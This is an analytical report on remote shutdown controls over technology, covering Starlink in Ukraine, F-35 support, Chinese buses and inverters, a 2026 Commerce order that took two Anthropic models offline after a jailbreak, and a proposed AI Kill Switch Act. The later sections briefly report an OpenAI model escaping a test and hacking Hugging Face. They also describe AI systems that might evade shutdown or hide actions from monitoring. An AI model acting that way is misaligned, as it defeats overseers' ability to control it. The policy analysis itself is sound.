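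SpaceX probably did shut off Starlink in parts of Ukraine's Kherson region in late September 2022. Reuters reported in July 2025 that Musk had told an engineer to cut coverage in areas that included parts of the region, where Ukraine was counter-attacking. SpaceX reportedly deactivated at least a hundred terminals, and Ukrainian troops lost contact with their drones. Musk reportedly feared that a Russian defeat would lead to a nuclear strike. SpaceX called the report inaccurate but did not say which parts were wrong.

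SpaceX controlled the service both times, and no evidence has emerged that a government asked for either decision. The refusal left the naval drones without a connection their operators had expected, but a shutdown is worse for soldiers who already rely on the service, because they lose it in the middle of a battle.

In 2023 the Pentagon signed a contract to pay for Starlink service in Ukraine. By the end of 2024 Ukraine also had access to Starshield, an encrypted version that SpaceX built for governments and armed forces. In February 2025 Reuters reported that American negotiators had raised the possibility of cutting off Starlink while pressing Ukraine for a deal on its minerals. Musk denied the report, and the service continued.

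### How SpaceX cut off Russian terminals in 2026

SpaceX has never officially sold Starlink in Russia. Russian troops got terminals through third countries, with accounts in other people's names, and reports of their use at the front date from 2024. In late 2025 Rubikon, a Russian military drone unit, began attaching terminals to attack drones. The satellite connection lets an operator steer by live video from far away, while an ordinary radio link fades with distance and is easy to jam. Rubikon's drones could then hit moving vehicles on the road from Pokrovsk to Dnipro, a main supply route for Ukraine's army, according to Meduza's *How Ukraine's military uses Starlink* (2026).

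On 27 January 2026 a drone reportedly guided through Starlink hit a passenger train in the Kharkiv region and killed six people. By 31 January Ukraine and SpaceX had introduced a speed limit that disconnected terminals if they moved too fast. TWZ's *Russian Forces In Ukraine Scramble To Overcome Musk's Starlink Restrictions* gives the limit as about 75 to 90 km/h, just below the cruising speed of the Russian drones. SpaceX could apply the limit quickly because it did not need to know who owned a terminal. But the limit did not affect Russian terminals in trenches and command posts, and it also disconnected Ukrainian drones that had no exemption.

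To cut off the rest, SpaceX had to tell Russian terminals from Ukrainian ones, which were often only a few kilometres away. Account details were little help because, according to The Insider, only half of Ukraine's roughly 200,000 terminals had come through official channels. On 2 February Ukraine's defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, announced a "whitelist" of approved terminals; SpaceX would disconnect all others in Ukraine. Soldiers registered theirs through DELTA, the army's battlefield management system, while civilians and companies used public service centres or Diia, the state's online portal.

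The main cut-off came on 5 February, when Russian troops reported that terminals had stopped working along the front. The Washington Times (2026) quoted Musk saying that the steps against unauthorised Russian use seemed to "have worked".

Registration changed the default from open to locked, so a Starlink terminal in Ukraine now worked only if the Ukrainian government had vouched for it. SpaceX still controlled access, but it relied on the government to list which terminals to leave on. Ukraine had asked for the restrictions, and SpaceX applied them to the Russian forces they were meant to stop, so this was declared use.

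### What the cut-off did to Russian forces

The strongest claims about the cut-off's effects came from people with a reason to exaggerate. Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defence minister, said Russian units had "lost all control" and assaults had stopped in many places, according to bne IntelliNews' *Ukraine says Russian frontline activity drops after Starlink terminals blocked* (2026). A pro-Ukrainian partisan group said a Russian assault team of twelve had been killed by friendly fire after losing communications, but TWZ could not verify this. Russian officials said the cut-off had made no difference, but Russian military bloggers contradicted them. Because the bloggers support the war, their complaints are better evidence of serious disruption than claims from the Ukrainian side.

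Ukraine's General Staff recorded 338 clashes on 1 February and no more than 200 on any day from 2 to 8 February. The daily average for January and February was about 180, so 1 February was an unusually violent day. The decline also began before the main cut-off on 5 February.

Ukrainian troops then advanced in the south, gaining more than 200 square kilometres in less than a week, according to one calculation based on data from the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group. A more cautious estimate for part of the same front was 49 square kilometres. NATO officials linked the advance to Russia's loss of Starlink, but Ukraine had also moved large forces to the area. From 10 February, Russia's own internet censor also slowed Telegram, the messaging app that many Russian units used to share coordinates and drone video. In *How Will the Loss of Starlink and Telegram Impact Russia's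 Military?*, Kolomychenko (2026) expected the two restrictions together to cause "inconvenience and inefficiency", but not a collapse of command.

The effect on long-range drones is clearer. Rubikon had regularly published videos of strikes deep behind the Ukrainian front, but The Insider found none from the start of February onward. Ukrainian soldiers also noticed that one type of drone had stopped attacking supply routes in the Dnipropetrovsk region. Rubikon could have kept striking without publishing the videos, but it had little reason to hide successes it had been advertising for months.

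The cut-off also caused minor problems for Ukraine. Some of its soldiers lost their connections because they had not registered in time. Officials at first updated the list only once a day, so even soldiers who had applied might have to wait. Nobody has published a count of the terminals affected. OSW's *Russians cut off from the Starlink system. Day 1448 of the war* reports that most users had registered before the cut-off, and cites Beskrestnov's view that it caused Ukrainian forces no serious problems.

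### How the Russians adapted

Russian troops first tried to get back onto Starlink by paying Ukrainians to register terminals. One Russian drone channel claimed to know of 200 successful cases. Ukrainian officials said Russians were also pressing the families of prisoners of war to register terminals in their own names. A Ukrainian hacker group set up fake registration services on Telegram, and Russians sent it the locations of nearly 2,500 terminals and almost $6,000 in fees.

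Russia also turned to equipment that SpaceX could not control. By 9 February it was delivering terminals for its own Yamal and Express satellites to the front in large numbers, and its drones were making more use of mesh networks, in which each radio passes signals to the next. The Russian satellites were a poor replacement because they orbit much higher than Starlink's, which delays the signal, and the terminals' large dishes are hard to set up and easy for Ukrainian drones to spot. Some units went back to field telephones connected by cable. Ukrainians estimated that rebuilding the Russian command system would take up to six months.

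Russia also had a longer-term substitute in Rassvet, its own network of low-orbit satellites. In October, *As Starlink Falters for Ukraine, Russia's Rival Rassvet Network Is Already Flying* (Kirichenko, 2026) described the network as small and partly broken, but already steering drones over the front. In November, Ukrainian military intelligence said that Russia was using Rassvet for military communications (Flynn, 2026, *Russia using own version of Starlink for military comms over Ukraine*). So the cut-off gave Ukraine an advantage for months, but not a permanent one. Russia probably wanted such a network anyway, and losing Starlink made it more urgent.

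### The speed limit turned on Ukraine

Ukraine's own drones needed to fly faster than the January 2026 speed limit. SpaceX let them do so through special military Starshield accounts, which were exempt. Militarnyi's *Restrictions on Starlink* (2026) reports that the current contract runs to April 2027 and that Germany pays for it.

On the night of 13–14 October 2026, Ukrainian drones using these accounts began to lose their connections. Reports disagree about the order of events, but the speed at which connections failed varied from about 60 to 161 km/h. At least three units lost connection at around 75 km/h, close to the limit for ordinary terminals, so the military accounts may temporarily have lost their exemption. The limit then settled at about 161 km/h for around ten days. The limit returned in November, and President Volodymyr Zelensky said it affected the whole front line and the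 occupied territories, according to Reuters' *Zelenskiy says Starshield speed limited again, hampering Ukraine's defences* (2026).

SpaceX denied in November that it had imposed any restriction and blamed a technical problem. But 161 km/h is 100 miles per hour, a round number that is more likely to be someone's choice than the result of a fault. The limit also returned after nearly three weeks at full speed.

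Who ordered the limit is still in dispute. The Straits Times' *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House* (2026) cites two American officials and a Western official who said the order came from inside the White House and that Pentagon leaders had received a message to slow Ukraine's service. AFP's *Musk suggests US govt behind any slowdown in Ukraine's Starshield system* (2026) quotes Musk as saying that Starshield systems are "owned and controlled by the US government". CBS News' *Musk chose to restrict Ukraine's access to SpaceX satellite network, sources say* attributes the decision to Musk, as does the Wall Street Journal, according to Reuters' *Musk ordered slowdown of Starlink service used by Ukraine's military, WSJ reports* (2026).

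*'It wasn't me, and I don't think it was Elon'* (Arhirova, 2026) collects the administration's statements, which did not settle the matter either. President Trump denied giving the order and at first doubted that Musk had. Secretary of State Marco Rubio and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth denied any government involvement, and Vice President JD Vance said that Musk "runs a private corporation". On 22 October Trump said of Musk, "he put it back", but Ukrainian officials still saw the limit in force the next day.

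These accounts are compatible if somebody in the White House made a request and Musk had SpaceX carry it out, but no published document shows this. A formal shutter-control order over satellite pictures would have required a determination from a cabinet secretary. Here the government and the company each had some control over the service, and each could say the other was responsible. On 19 October DeLauro and McCollum (2026), the senior Democrats on the House committee and subcommittee that fund the Pentagon, asked Hegseth who had authorised the restrictions and "under what authority". Four weeks later, the government had not publicly explained the restrictions.

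The restrictions were most likely meant to press Ukraine to stop bombing Russian refineries. Trump wanted the attacks to end because he blamed them for high fuel prices before the November elections, and his envoys had complained about them to Ukrainian officials on 9 October. If that was the aim, limiting Starshield was an odd way to pursue it, because Starshield does not work over Russia and the drones that hit refineries do not use it. The restrictions also failed to stop the attacks. *The real cost of Ukraine's Starshield limits* (Cook, 2026) reports that Ukraine resumed them on 15 October after a pause of several days, one day after the first restrictions.

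The speed limit mostly harmed Ukraine's air defences. Ukraine shoots down Russian attack drones with fast interceptor drones, which lost contact with their operators above 161 km/h. Meanwhile, Russia was using many more jet-powered drones. Ukraine's prime minister expected up to 6,500 of them in November, twelve times as many as in August. Zelensky blamed the limit for successful attacks on electrical substations. Andrii Biletskyi, who commands an army corps, said that the limit had affected his operations briefly and that civilians had suffered more.

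Within nine months, a control that SpaceX had introduced to help Ukraine was used against Ukraine. This was expansion to a new target, and it was technically easy because the speed limit already existed. If the White House requested it, it was also informal use. Ukraine had asked for the original restrictions and its allies were paying for the service, but neither gave Ukraine any control over the exemption.

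Ukraine has started looking for substitutes for Starlink. *Tethered to Starlink* (Kuragina, 2026) explains that it is hard to replace because, since spring 2026, Ukrainian drones have relied on SpaceX's satellites to hit moving vehicles dozens or even hundreds of kilometres behind the front. By the end of November, Ukraine appeared to be adopting an Israeli satellite system for some drones (Axe, 2026, *Ukraine May Have Found Its Starlink Replacement*), but there was still little evidence that this system could replace Starlink more widely.

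### HIMARS launchers and the F-35

With weapons, the seller's government is usually involved from the start, because it has to approve the export. In December 2022 the Wall Street Journal reported that the Pentagon had secretly modified the 20 HIMARS truck-mounted launchers it had given Ukraine so that they could not fire ATACMS, a missile with a range of up to 300 kilometres. They could still fire smaller rockets with a range of about 80 kilometres. The United States had refused to supply ATACMS, and the modification also prevented Ukraine from using any it obtained from another country.

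The American government made the change itself, apparently before delivery, to keep Ukraine from striking deep inside Russia and widening the war. It was therefore a built-in restriction, like North Korea's fixed-channel radios, rather than a remote control. In October 2023 the United States began supplying ATACMS and Ukraine began firing them, so somebody had presumably removed the restriction from at least some launchers.

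Another worry was that the F-35, an American fighter jet that many allied countries fly, had a "kill switch". In March 2025, during the American pause in aid to Ukraine, a spokesman for Hensoldt, a German maker of military radars, told the newspaper Bild that the switch was more than a rumour. The Pentagon office that runs the F-35 programme denied that it existed, and nobody has produced evidence of one.

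The allies do depend on the United States, however. Kellerman's *This Chip will Self-Destruct* quotes an article by the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, whose sources also knew of no literal switch. But a former American defence official told them that the F-35 relied on a "kill chain" that was "essentially controlled by the United States". The aircraft needs regular software updates and a steady supply of parts from a shared international pool. It also needs mission data files, which help its computers recognise enemy radars. Specialists prepare these files mainly at an American air base in Florida.

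If the United States withheld parts and data from an F-35 customer, the aircraft would gradually become harder to repair and less able to detect new threats. They would still fly the next day, whereas a kill switch would ground them at once. An ally might therefore finish a short war before the loss mattered much, but not a long one. The American government and Lockheed Martin, the manufacturer, share this power. There is no public evidence that they have used it against an F-35 customer, so it counts as idle.

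The suspicion affected some purchases but not others. Canada ordered a review of its F-35 purchase in March 2025, and Spain ruled out the aircraft that August, though Spain also wanted to spend its defence budget in Europe. The chairman of the Danish parliament's defence committee said in March that he regretted helping to choose the F-35, but in October Denmark's government decided to buy 16 more. No European company sells a comparable stealth fighter, so a buyer who distrusts the United States has to either depend on it anyway or accept a less capable aircraft.

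### Stolen tractors and chip factories

In spring 2022 Russian troops took nearly $5 million worth of farm machines from a John Deere dealer in Melitopol, an occupied city in southern Ukraine. They included combine harvesters that cost about $300,000 each. CNN reported that some of the machines travelled more than 1,100 kilometres to Chechnya, where the thieves found that somebody had locked them remotely. The dealer used GPS to track the machines to a farm near Grozny.

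Deere had built the connection for servicing and fleet management. Either the company or its dealer used it to lock the machines, but it is unclear which. No report mentions a request from the Ukrainian government, and the owner would probably not have needed one to disable its own stolen property. The thieves could not drive the machines, but they kept them. CNN's source said that they were looking for experts to bypass the lock and could still sell the parts.

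The ASML case involves far more valuable machines and a far less certain threat. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, including those used for AI. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of those chips, uses the machines in its factories. Bloomberg reported in May 2024 that American officials had asked their Dutch and Taiwanese counterparts what would happen to the machines if China invaded Taiwan. ASML assured the Dutch government that it could disable the machines remotely.

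The ability to shut the machines down remotely may add little, because an invader would already struggle to keep them running without frequent maintenance, updates and parts from ASML. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, made a similar point in 2022 when he said an invasion would leave the factories inoperable because they depended on constant contact with foreign suppliers. ASML controls the remote shutdown, and TSMC can reportedly also shut the machines down. Governments have reportedly asked whether this control exists, but none has publicly asked for it to be used. It has not been used, but it may already have some deterrent value, since China now has less reason to expect that it could capture working factories.

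### A bus in a Norwegian mine

In 2025 Ruter, the public transport authority for Oslo and the surrounding region, tested two of its buses for hidden connections. It drove them into a disused mine, where outside radio signals could not interfere. One was a new electric bus from Yutong, a Chinese manufacturer, and the other was an older model from VDL, a Dutch one.

The VDL bus could not receive software over the air. Yutong could reach its bus through a mobile connection with a Romanian SIM card, and had access to the software updates, diagnostics and the system that controls the battery and power supply. Ruter concluded that Yutong could in theory stop the bus or make it unusable, but could not steer it. The cameras were not connected to the internet.

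Yutong controlled the connection, but there was no sign that the company had used it to stop a bus or that China's government had asked it to. Yutong said it followed local law and used the data only for maintenance and improvements. Many Western vehicles receive updates in much the same way, so the test found an ordinary commercial feature controlled by a company that European governments had reason to distrust.

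The discovery led Ruter to announce stricter security requirements for future purchases and to begin work on firewalls and a way to delay incoming updates so that its staff could inspect them first. Transport authorities in Denmark and Britain, which also had hundreds of Yutong buses between them, opened their own inquiries. None of them had to scrap the buses, because the control was default-open, meaning an operator could cut the connection and keep driving, though it would lose remote updates. Owners of a Starlink terminal don't have this option, because the terminal is useless without its connection.

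### Chinese solar inverters

An inverter converts the current from solar panels into the kind the electricity grid uses. Most modern inverters connect to the internet so that the manufacturer can monitor and update them, and owners of large plants usually put a firewall between the inverters and the internet. In May 2025 Reuters reported that American experts had taken apart some Chinese inverters and batteries and found communication devices, including cellular radios, that the product documents did not mention. Such a device could let someone reach the inverter without going through the firewall.

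Reuters could not establish how many devices the experts had found, and its sources did not name the manufacturers. An undocumented radio may be a deliberate back door or a part left over from a model sold elsewhere. China's embassy in Washington objected to what it called the distortion of China's infrastructure achievements. There is no public evidence that anyone has used the devices or that China's government asked for them.

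However, one inverter company had already shown that it could disable its products without a hidden radio. In November 2024, inverters made by Deye, a Chinese company, stopped working in the United States and some other countries. On-screen messages reportedly told owners that they could not use the product where they were. Deye had given another company, Sol-Ark, the exclusive right to sell its inverters in the United States, and many of the disabled machines had apparently reached the country by other routes. Deye's motive seems to have been commercial, and the customers who lost power may not have known that they had bought from an unauthorised seller.

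The risk from one disabled inverter is small, but a grid has to balance supply and demand every second, so switching off a few gigawatts at once could cause a blackout. Chinese-made inverters handle more than 200 gigawatts of Europe's solar capacity, according to an industry estimate that Reuters cited. Before the Reuters report, in November 2024, Lithuania's parliament banned remote access from China to solar, wind and battery installations of more than 100 kilowatts, effective May 2025. Owners could keep Chinese inverters if they blocked the manufacturer's access to the remote controls. In January 2026 the European Commission went further and proposed rules that could force operators in critical sectors to phase out equipment from suppliers it considers high-risk.

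These buyers acted without proof that a government had used a control, and in some cases without proof that one existed. China has been similarly suspicious of American technology, and has questioned Nvidia about possible back doors in its AI chips. It is much harder for a manufacturer to prove that its product has no remote switch than to prove that it has one, especially when software updates could add one later. Lithuania's approach avoids this problem because plant owners who have blocked the manufacturer's access no longer have to trust its claim that there is no switch.

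## The June 2026 order that took two AI models offline

European buyers of Chinese solar inverters feared that a government might order a supplier to cut off its foreign customers. The United States gave one of its own companies such an order on 12 June 2026, when the Commerce Department told Anthropic, an AI developer, to stop giving foreign nationals access to its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to tell which users were foreign nationals, so it switched both models off for everyone.

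### From release to reversal

Anthropic released the models on 9 June. They were two versions of one underlying model (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards, including smaller AI systems that block requests for help with hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of trusted organisations, for defending against cyberattacks.

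Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly passed the findings to the Treasury secretary, and the order followed within about a day, according to Rasser (2026) in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday. It said the company now needed a licence before letting any "foreign person" in the world use either model, including foreigners on its own staff. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but gave no reason, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of Bloomberg's report. Anthropic cut off every user's access to both models that night and announced the order, but its older models kept running.

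Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. A week later Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order. On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 without a licence, but Fable 5 stayed offline. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he reserved the right to change the list "at any time".

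Lutnick lifted the whole order on 30 June, announcing that "the controls in the June 12 letter are withdrawn" (Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 the next day.

DW cites a letter in which Lutnick tied the reversal to commitments from Anthropic, such as proactively detecting and fixing security risks. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, though it also blocks more harmless coding requests. The company also promised to give the government earlier access to its most capable models, report serious jailbreaks quickly, and set aside staff and computing power for joint research. Some of this continued earlier work. Although the law no longer required a licence, Anthropic said it was still coordinating with the government on which other partners would get Mythos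 5.

### Whether answering a prompt is an export

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets Commerce tell a single company that it needs a licence for a particular export. The requirement takes effect immediately, without the public comment that a new rule normally involves. Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to stop American companies from selling chips or chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls the June order unprecedented in breadth because it covered every foreigner in the world.

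The letter relied on a rule against exports that could help the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia, and on a 2018 law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies (Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026)). Neither supports the order unless Anthropic was exporting something.

Export law covers information as well as goods. Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. The rule could plausibly apply to a foreign engineer at Anthropic who handles a model's weights, the numbers that make up the model. Customers type prompts and get answers, but the weights stay on the company's servers.

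Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that this is probably not a "release", because Commerce said in 2016 that merely potential access to a technology does not count as one. Commerce also published three opinions between 2009 and 2014 that treated remote use of cloud software as outside the export rules. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the rules to remote access, which suggests that its members thought Commerce lacked that power.

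The government could reply that a model's answers are controlled technology. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers this arguable for answers that would help someone carry out a cyberattack. But Lutnick's letter restricted the models as a whole, including answers on harmless subjects such as cooking. The government could also point to distillation, in which a rival sends a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. But as Harvard Law Review points out, giving a foreigner in the United States an ordinary compiled program is not a deemed export, even though an expert can laboriously reconstruct the source code from it.

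For ordinary users, the case against the order looks stronger than the case for it. But no court has decided the question, because Legion dropped its suit once access returned, as its law firm, Spencer Fane, reports in *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). The government never had to defend its reading of the law and remains free to use it again.

### How serious the jailbreak was

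David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI whom Rozenshtein quotes, gave the fullest account of the government's reasons. He said that a "highly credible trusted partner" had shown that the jailbreak made a cyber weapon usable, and that officials imposed the order only after Anthropic refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks (S&P Global (2026)).

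Anthropic disputed how much the jailbreak revealed. On the night of the order, the company said the technique had exposed only a few minor, already known software flaws (*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026). It later reported that several weaker models could find the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, but every other model Anthropic tested could do the same, including its own much smaller Haiku 4.5. Anthropic added that government testers had since examined both the old and new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong.

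These tests show what Amazon's researchers got out of the model, but they are weaker evidence of what someone else might have got. Fable 5 contained the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which Anthropic describes as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. Only the safeguards kept the public from using those abilities, and Anthropic concedes that someone will probably find a jailbreak that defeats them broadly. An official who saw one bypass three days after release had reason to worry about more. That is a good reason to demand a quick fix, but a weaker one for cutting off every foreigner in the world, especially while similar models stayed on sale.

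### The charge of political hostility

Some observers suspected the order was punishment. Earlier in 2026 Anthropic had sought limits on how the military could use its models. President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then labelled the company a supply-chain risk and told federal agencies to stop using its products. In August a federal judge found those measures "illegal and baseless", according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). The ruling did not concern the June order, which came from a different department under a different law.

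Hegseth publicly celebrated the June order, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking abilities. Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick whether Commerce had judged all models by the same standard (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026).

Some evidence also counts against the charge. The warning came from Amazon, which is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, though the two also compete. The government put a model from OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, through reviews that OpenAI called unsustainable. Commerce withdrew the order after 18 days, once Anthropic had changed its safeguards, even though the Pentagon dispute was still in court. Bad relations may well have made officials quicker to take a harsh measure, but no public document shows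 that those relations caused the order.

### Why the order was easy to give and hard to aim

Most of what a government needs to use a remote control was already in place. Anthropic had the channel, because every prompt passed through servers that it ran or rented. It was also the key holder and could withdraw a model within hours, so Lutnick had to persuade or threaten only one company. An existing statute provided at least an arguable legal authority, and Kessler said that "is informed" letters do not need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications.

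Nobody had a way to cut off only foreigners. Anthropic had its users' account and payment details, but these do not reliably show nationality, and the order left no time to start checking passports. The order therefore also cut off Americans, including organisations that were using Mythos 5 to protect critical infrastructure. It also barred the foreign researchers at Anthropic who might have helped to fix the jailbreak.

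The second letter solved the problem with a list of approved users, much as Ukraine and SpaceX had done with Starlink terminals in February. But Commerce did not approve its list until two weeks after the cut-off.

The case is an imperfect guide to controls on chips. Commerce gave a legal order to a company that ran a service on central computers, and neither side used a switch inside a customer's hardware. A Claude user who goes offline loses the model, whereas a chip with a default-open control would keep working offline. The June order shows how quickly officials will act when a company can carry out their decision the same evening, but not whether a chip in a hostile owner's data centre would respond to a remote command.

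### What users, allies and rivals did

Legion told the court that losing Fable 5 was threatening its survival. Other customers could switch to Anthropic's older models or to competitors. Rasser warns that sudden cut-offs will push companies and governments towards cheaper Chinese models, and says that allies are already "routing around the United States". He gives no figures for customers who left and names no government that changed its plans because of the June order, so his warning remains a reasonable prediction. Axios reported that the loss of the models had already harmed allies' cyber defences.

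Rival developers had a reason to cooperate before they received similar letters. On 2 June, ten days before the order, Trump had set up a voluntary process for companies to show new models to the government up to 30 days before release. On 26 June another developer announced that it was releasing its next models first to a small group of partners at the government's request, and that it had shared the partners' names with officials. The company called this a short-term step, according to Mayer Brown.

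Such a request is informal use, like the request to Planet, but here an official openly linked cooperation to the threat of a formal order. Kessler told the House committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they stay out of the voluntary process. If Sacks's account is right, one company had already refused a request and then received an order.

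### The AI Kill Switch Act

On 23 July Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill to give the government a purpose-built shutdown power. The press release from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu (2026) said Commerce had to "awkwardly use an export law" in June. It also cited a newer incident in which an OpenAI model escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

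The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the US House of Representatives, would apply to AI systems that cost more than $100 million in computing power to develop. A company that offers such a system to others, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year, would have to be able to stop the system, shut it down, or suspend particular users. For a service like Claude, the bill would add little technically, since Anthropic managed a complete shutdown in one evening without any such law, but it would add the authority to order a shutdown.

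The Secretary of Homeland Security could give that order after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The secretary would first have to find that one of these incidents had occurred outside testing:

- someone or something interfered with a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- the system did something unintended that killed at least ten people or caused at least $100 million in damage
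- the system hid its abilities, intentions or actions from monitoring
- the system pursued a goal that its developer or operator had not intended

The response would have to be proportionate, and the secretary would have to report it to Congress. A company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours and go to a federal appeals court within 60 days, but asking for reconsideration would not suspend the order. Defying an order could cost a company up to $20 million a day.

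One objection is that the bill fits neither of the incidents its sponsors cite. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic Leadership* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face attack began inside a test and involved an unreleased model. The sponsors' draft is dated 13 July, before OpenAI disclosed the attack, which may explain why the bill doesn't fit it. The June jailbreak would probably not qualify either, because although researchers had persuaded Fable 5 to help them, the model had not resisted shutdown or caused any known damage. The bill also leaves export law unchanged, so Commerce could respond to another jailbreak with a similar letter.

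DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) raises two further problems. The government would still depend on companies to carry out its orders, and a capable model might learn to get around the switch. The bill's scope could also expand, because Homeland Security would update the definitions of the companies and systems it covers every year, by regulation. Singapore's parliament deliberately denied its ministers that kind of freedom when it limited police use of contact-tracing data. The American bill does, however, fix the list of incidents in law.

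In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected to their fourth-highest post, wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended in early January. Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, had proposed his own kill switch bill in September, but the Senate blocked Kennedy's attempt to speed up its passage, according to Mark (2026) in *Senate BLOCKS AI 'kill switch' bill*. If neither bill passes before the session ends, both will have to be reintroduced in the new Congress.

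## What predicted use, expansion and disuse

Public evidence shows that governments have used nine of the 19 controls in the table below, directly or through a company. Another seven have no known government use. The other three fit neither group: Clipper had hardly any users, satellite companies withheld pictures without a formal order, and no report connects a government with the lock on the stolen tractors.

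The ratings are rough judgements. "Cost" is the cost to the government that wants the control used, and "precision" is how well the control can single out its target. "Survival after use" is the chance that a control still works once someone has used it and others have noticed. "Substitution" is how easily the target can switch to something the key holder cannot control. For the four contact-tracing systems, only use by police counts.

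| Control | Key holder | Legal trigger | Cost | Precision | Survival after use | Substitution | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPS clock error | Pentagon | Presidential policy | High | Very low | Low | Easy | Declared use for ten years, then removed |
| Shutter control | Satellite companies | Decision by one cabinet secretary | Low | Medium | Medium | Getting easier | Formally idle, informal use |
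| Clipper chip | Two escrow agencies | Wiretap order | Low | High | Untested | Very easy | Abandoned |
| American wiretap access | Phone carriers | Court order | Low | High | High | Easy, with encrypted apps | Routine use, expansion |
| Phone location | Phone carriers | Warrant or police authorisation | Low | High | High | Hard | Routine use, expansion |
| Australian capability notices | Communications companies | Attorney-General and a second minister | Medium | Varies | Unknown | Medium | No known use; informal requests instead |
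| British notice to Apple | Apple | Home Secretary's notice | High | Low | Low | Medium | Used; Apple withdrew the feature |
| Internet shutdowns | Providers or a state gateway | Government order | High | Low | High | Hard | Repeated use, expansion |
| American shutdown powers | Phone and internet companies | President or federal procedure | Very high | Low | Unknown | Hard | Idle |
| TraceTogether data | Singapore's government | Police order | Medium | High | Medium | Medium | Expansion: one police request |
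| Luca data | Venue and health office jointly | None; federal ban | Medium | High | Low | Easy | Expansion: one confirmed police use |
| COVIDSafe data | Australia's government | None; federal ban | Medium | High | Low | Easy | No known police use |
| Apple and Google's tracing system | No single party | Varies | High | Low | Unknown | Easy | No known police use |
| Starlink in Ukraine | SpaceX | None public | Low | High | Medium | Slow | Declared use, then expansion |
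| F-35 parts and data | US government and Lockheed Martin | US government decision | Very high | High | Low | Very slow | Idle |
| John Deere lock | Company or dealer | None needed | None | High | Medium | Hard | Used, with no known government role |
| ASML remote shutdown | ASML, reportedly also TSMC | Unclear | Very high | High | Low | Very hard | Idle |
| Chinese buses and inverters | Manufacturers | Chinese intelligence law | High | High | Low | Easy: owner cuts the connection | No known state use |
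| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Anthropic | Commerce Department letter | Medium | Low | High | Easy | Used for 18 days |

### Four explanations

The most familiar prediction about systems like these is that they spread to new uses. The legal scholar Koops (2021), in *The concept of function creep*, found that hundreds of publications a year complained of function creep but that nobody had analysed the idea itself. He defines it as an "imperceptibly transformative", and therefore disputable, change in a data-processing system's proper purpose. An essay from the AI Now Institute, a research group, comes closer to a forecast than this definition does. It argues that function creep, which people treat as an exception, is how such systems normally work, because the ability to take on new functions is one of their core features.

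Six of the nine controls that governments used spread to a purpose, target or agency that their sponsors had not named. This count slightly overstates how often controls spread, because police use of TraceTogether or Luca was an expansion by definition. Few of the six spread "imperceptibly". The FCC extended wiretap access to broadband in a public ruling, and Ukrainian drone crews noticed the Starshield speed limit on the first night. TraceTogether fits that description best, because the minister who had promised that only contact tracers would use its data took months to notice the problem.

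The economist Robert Higgs argues in *Government Growth* that governments reversed much of their wartime expansion when the wars ended, but never all of it, so each crisis left the state permanently larger. He calls this a ratchet effect. In his account, wartime powers outlasted the emergency because they stayed in statutes and court rulings, and because people came to expect more from government. New York City's rent controls, for example, date from the Second World War.

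Higgs's own figures also show the limits of the argument. British government spending rose from 12.7% of GDP in 1913 to 26.2% in 1920, and had not fallen back by 1937. Sweden stayed out of the war, and its spending rose only from 10.4% to 10.9%. But by 1996 Sweden's spending had reached 64.1%, the highest of the 17 rich countries Higgs compares. Econlib (2014) quotes the economist Tyler Cowen, who concludes that most kinds of government growth would probably have happened without war.

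The ratchet describes emergency laws better than technical controls. Singapore and Australia introduced TraceTogether and COVIDSafe in response to the pandemic, but later shut the apps down and deleted nearly all the data. The Pentagon turned the GPS error off because of the Gulf War. The attacks of September 2001 gave the US government an obvious excuse to bring the error back, but within a week it confirmed that it would not.

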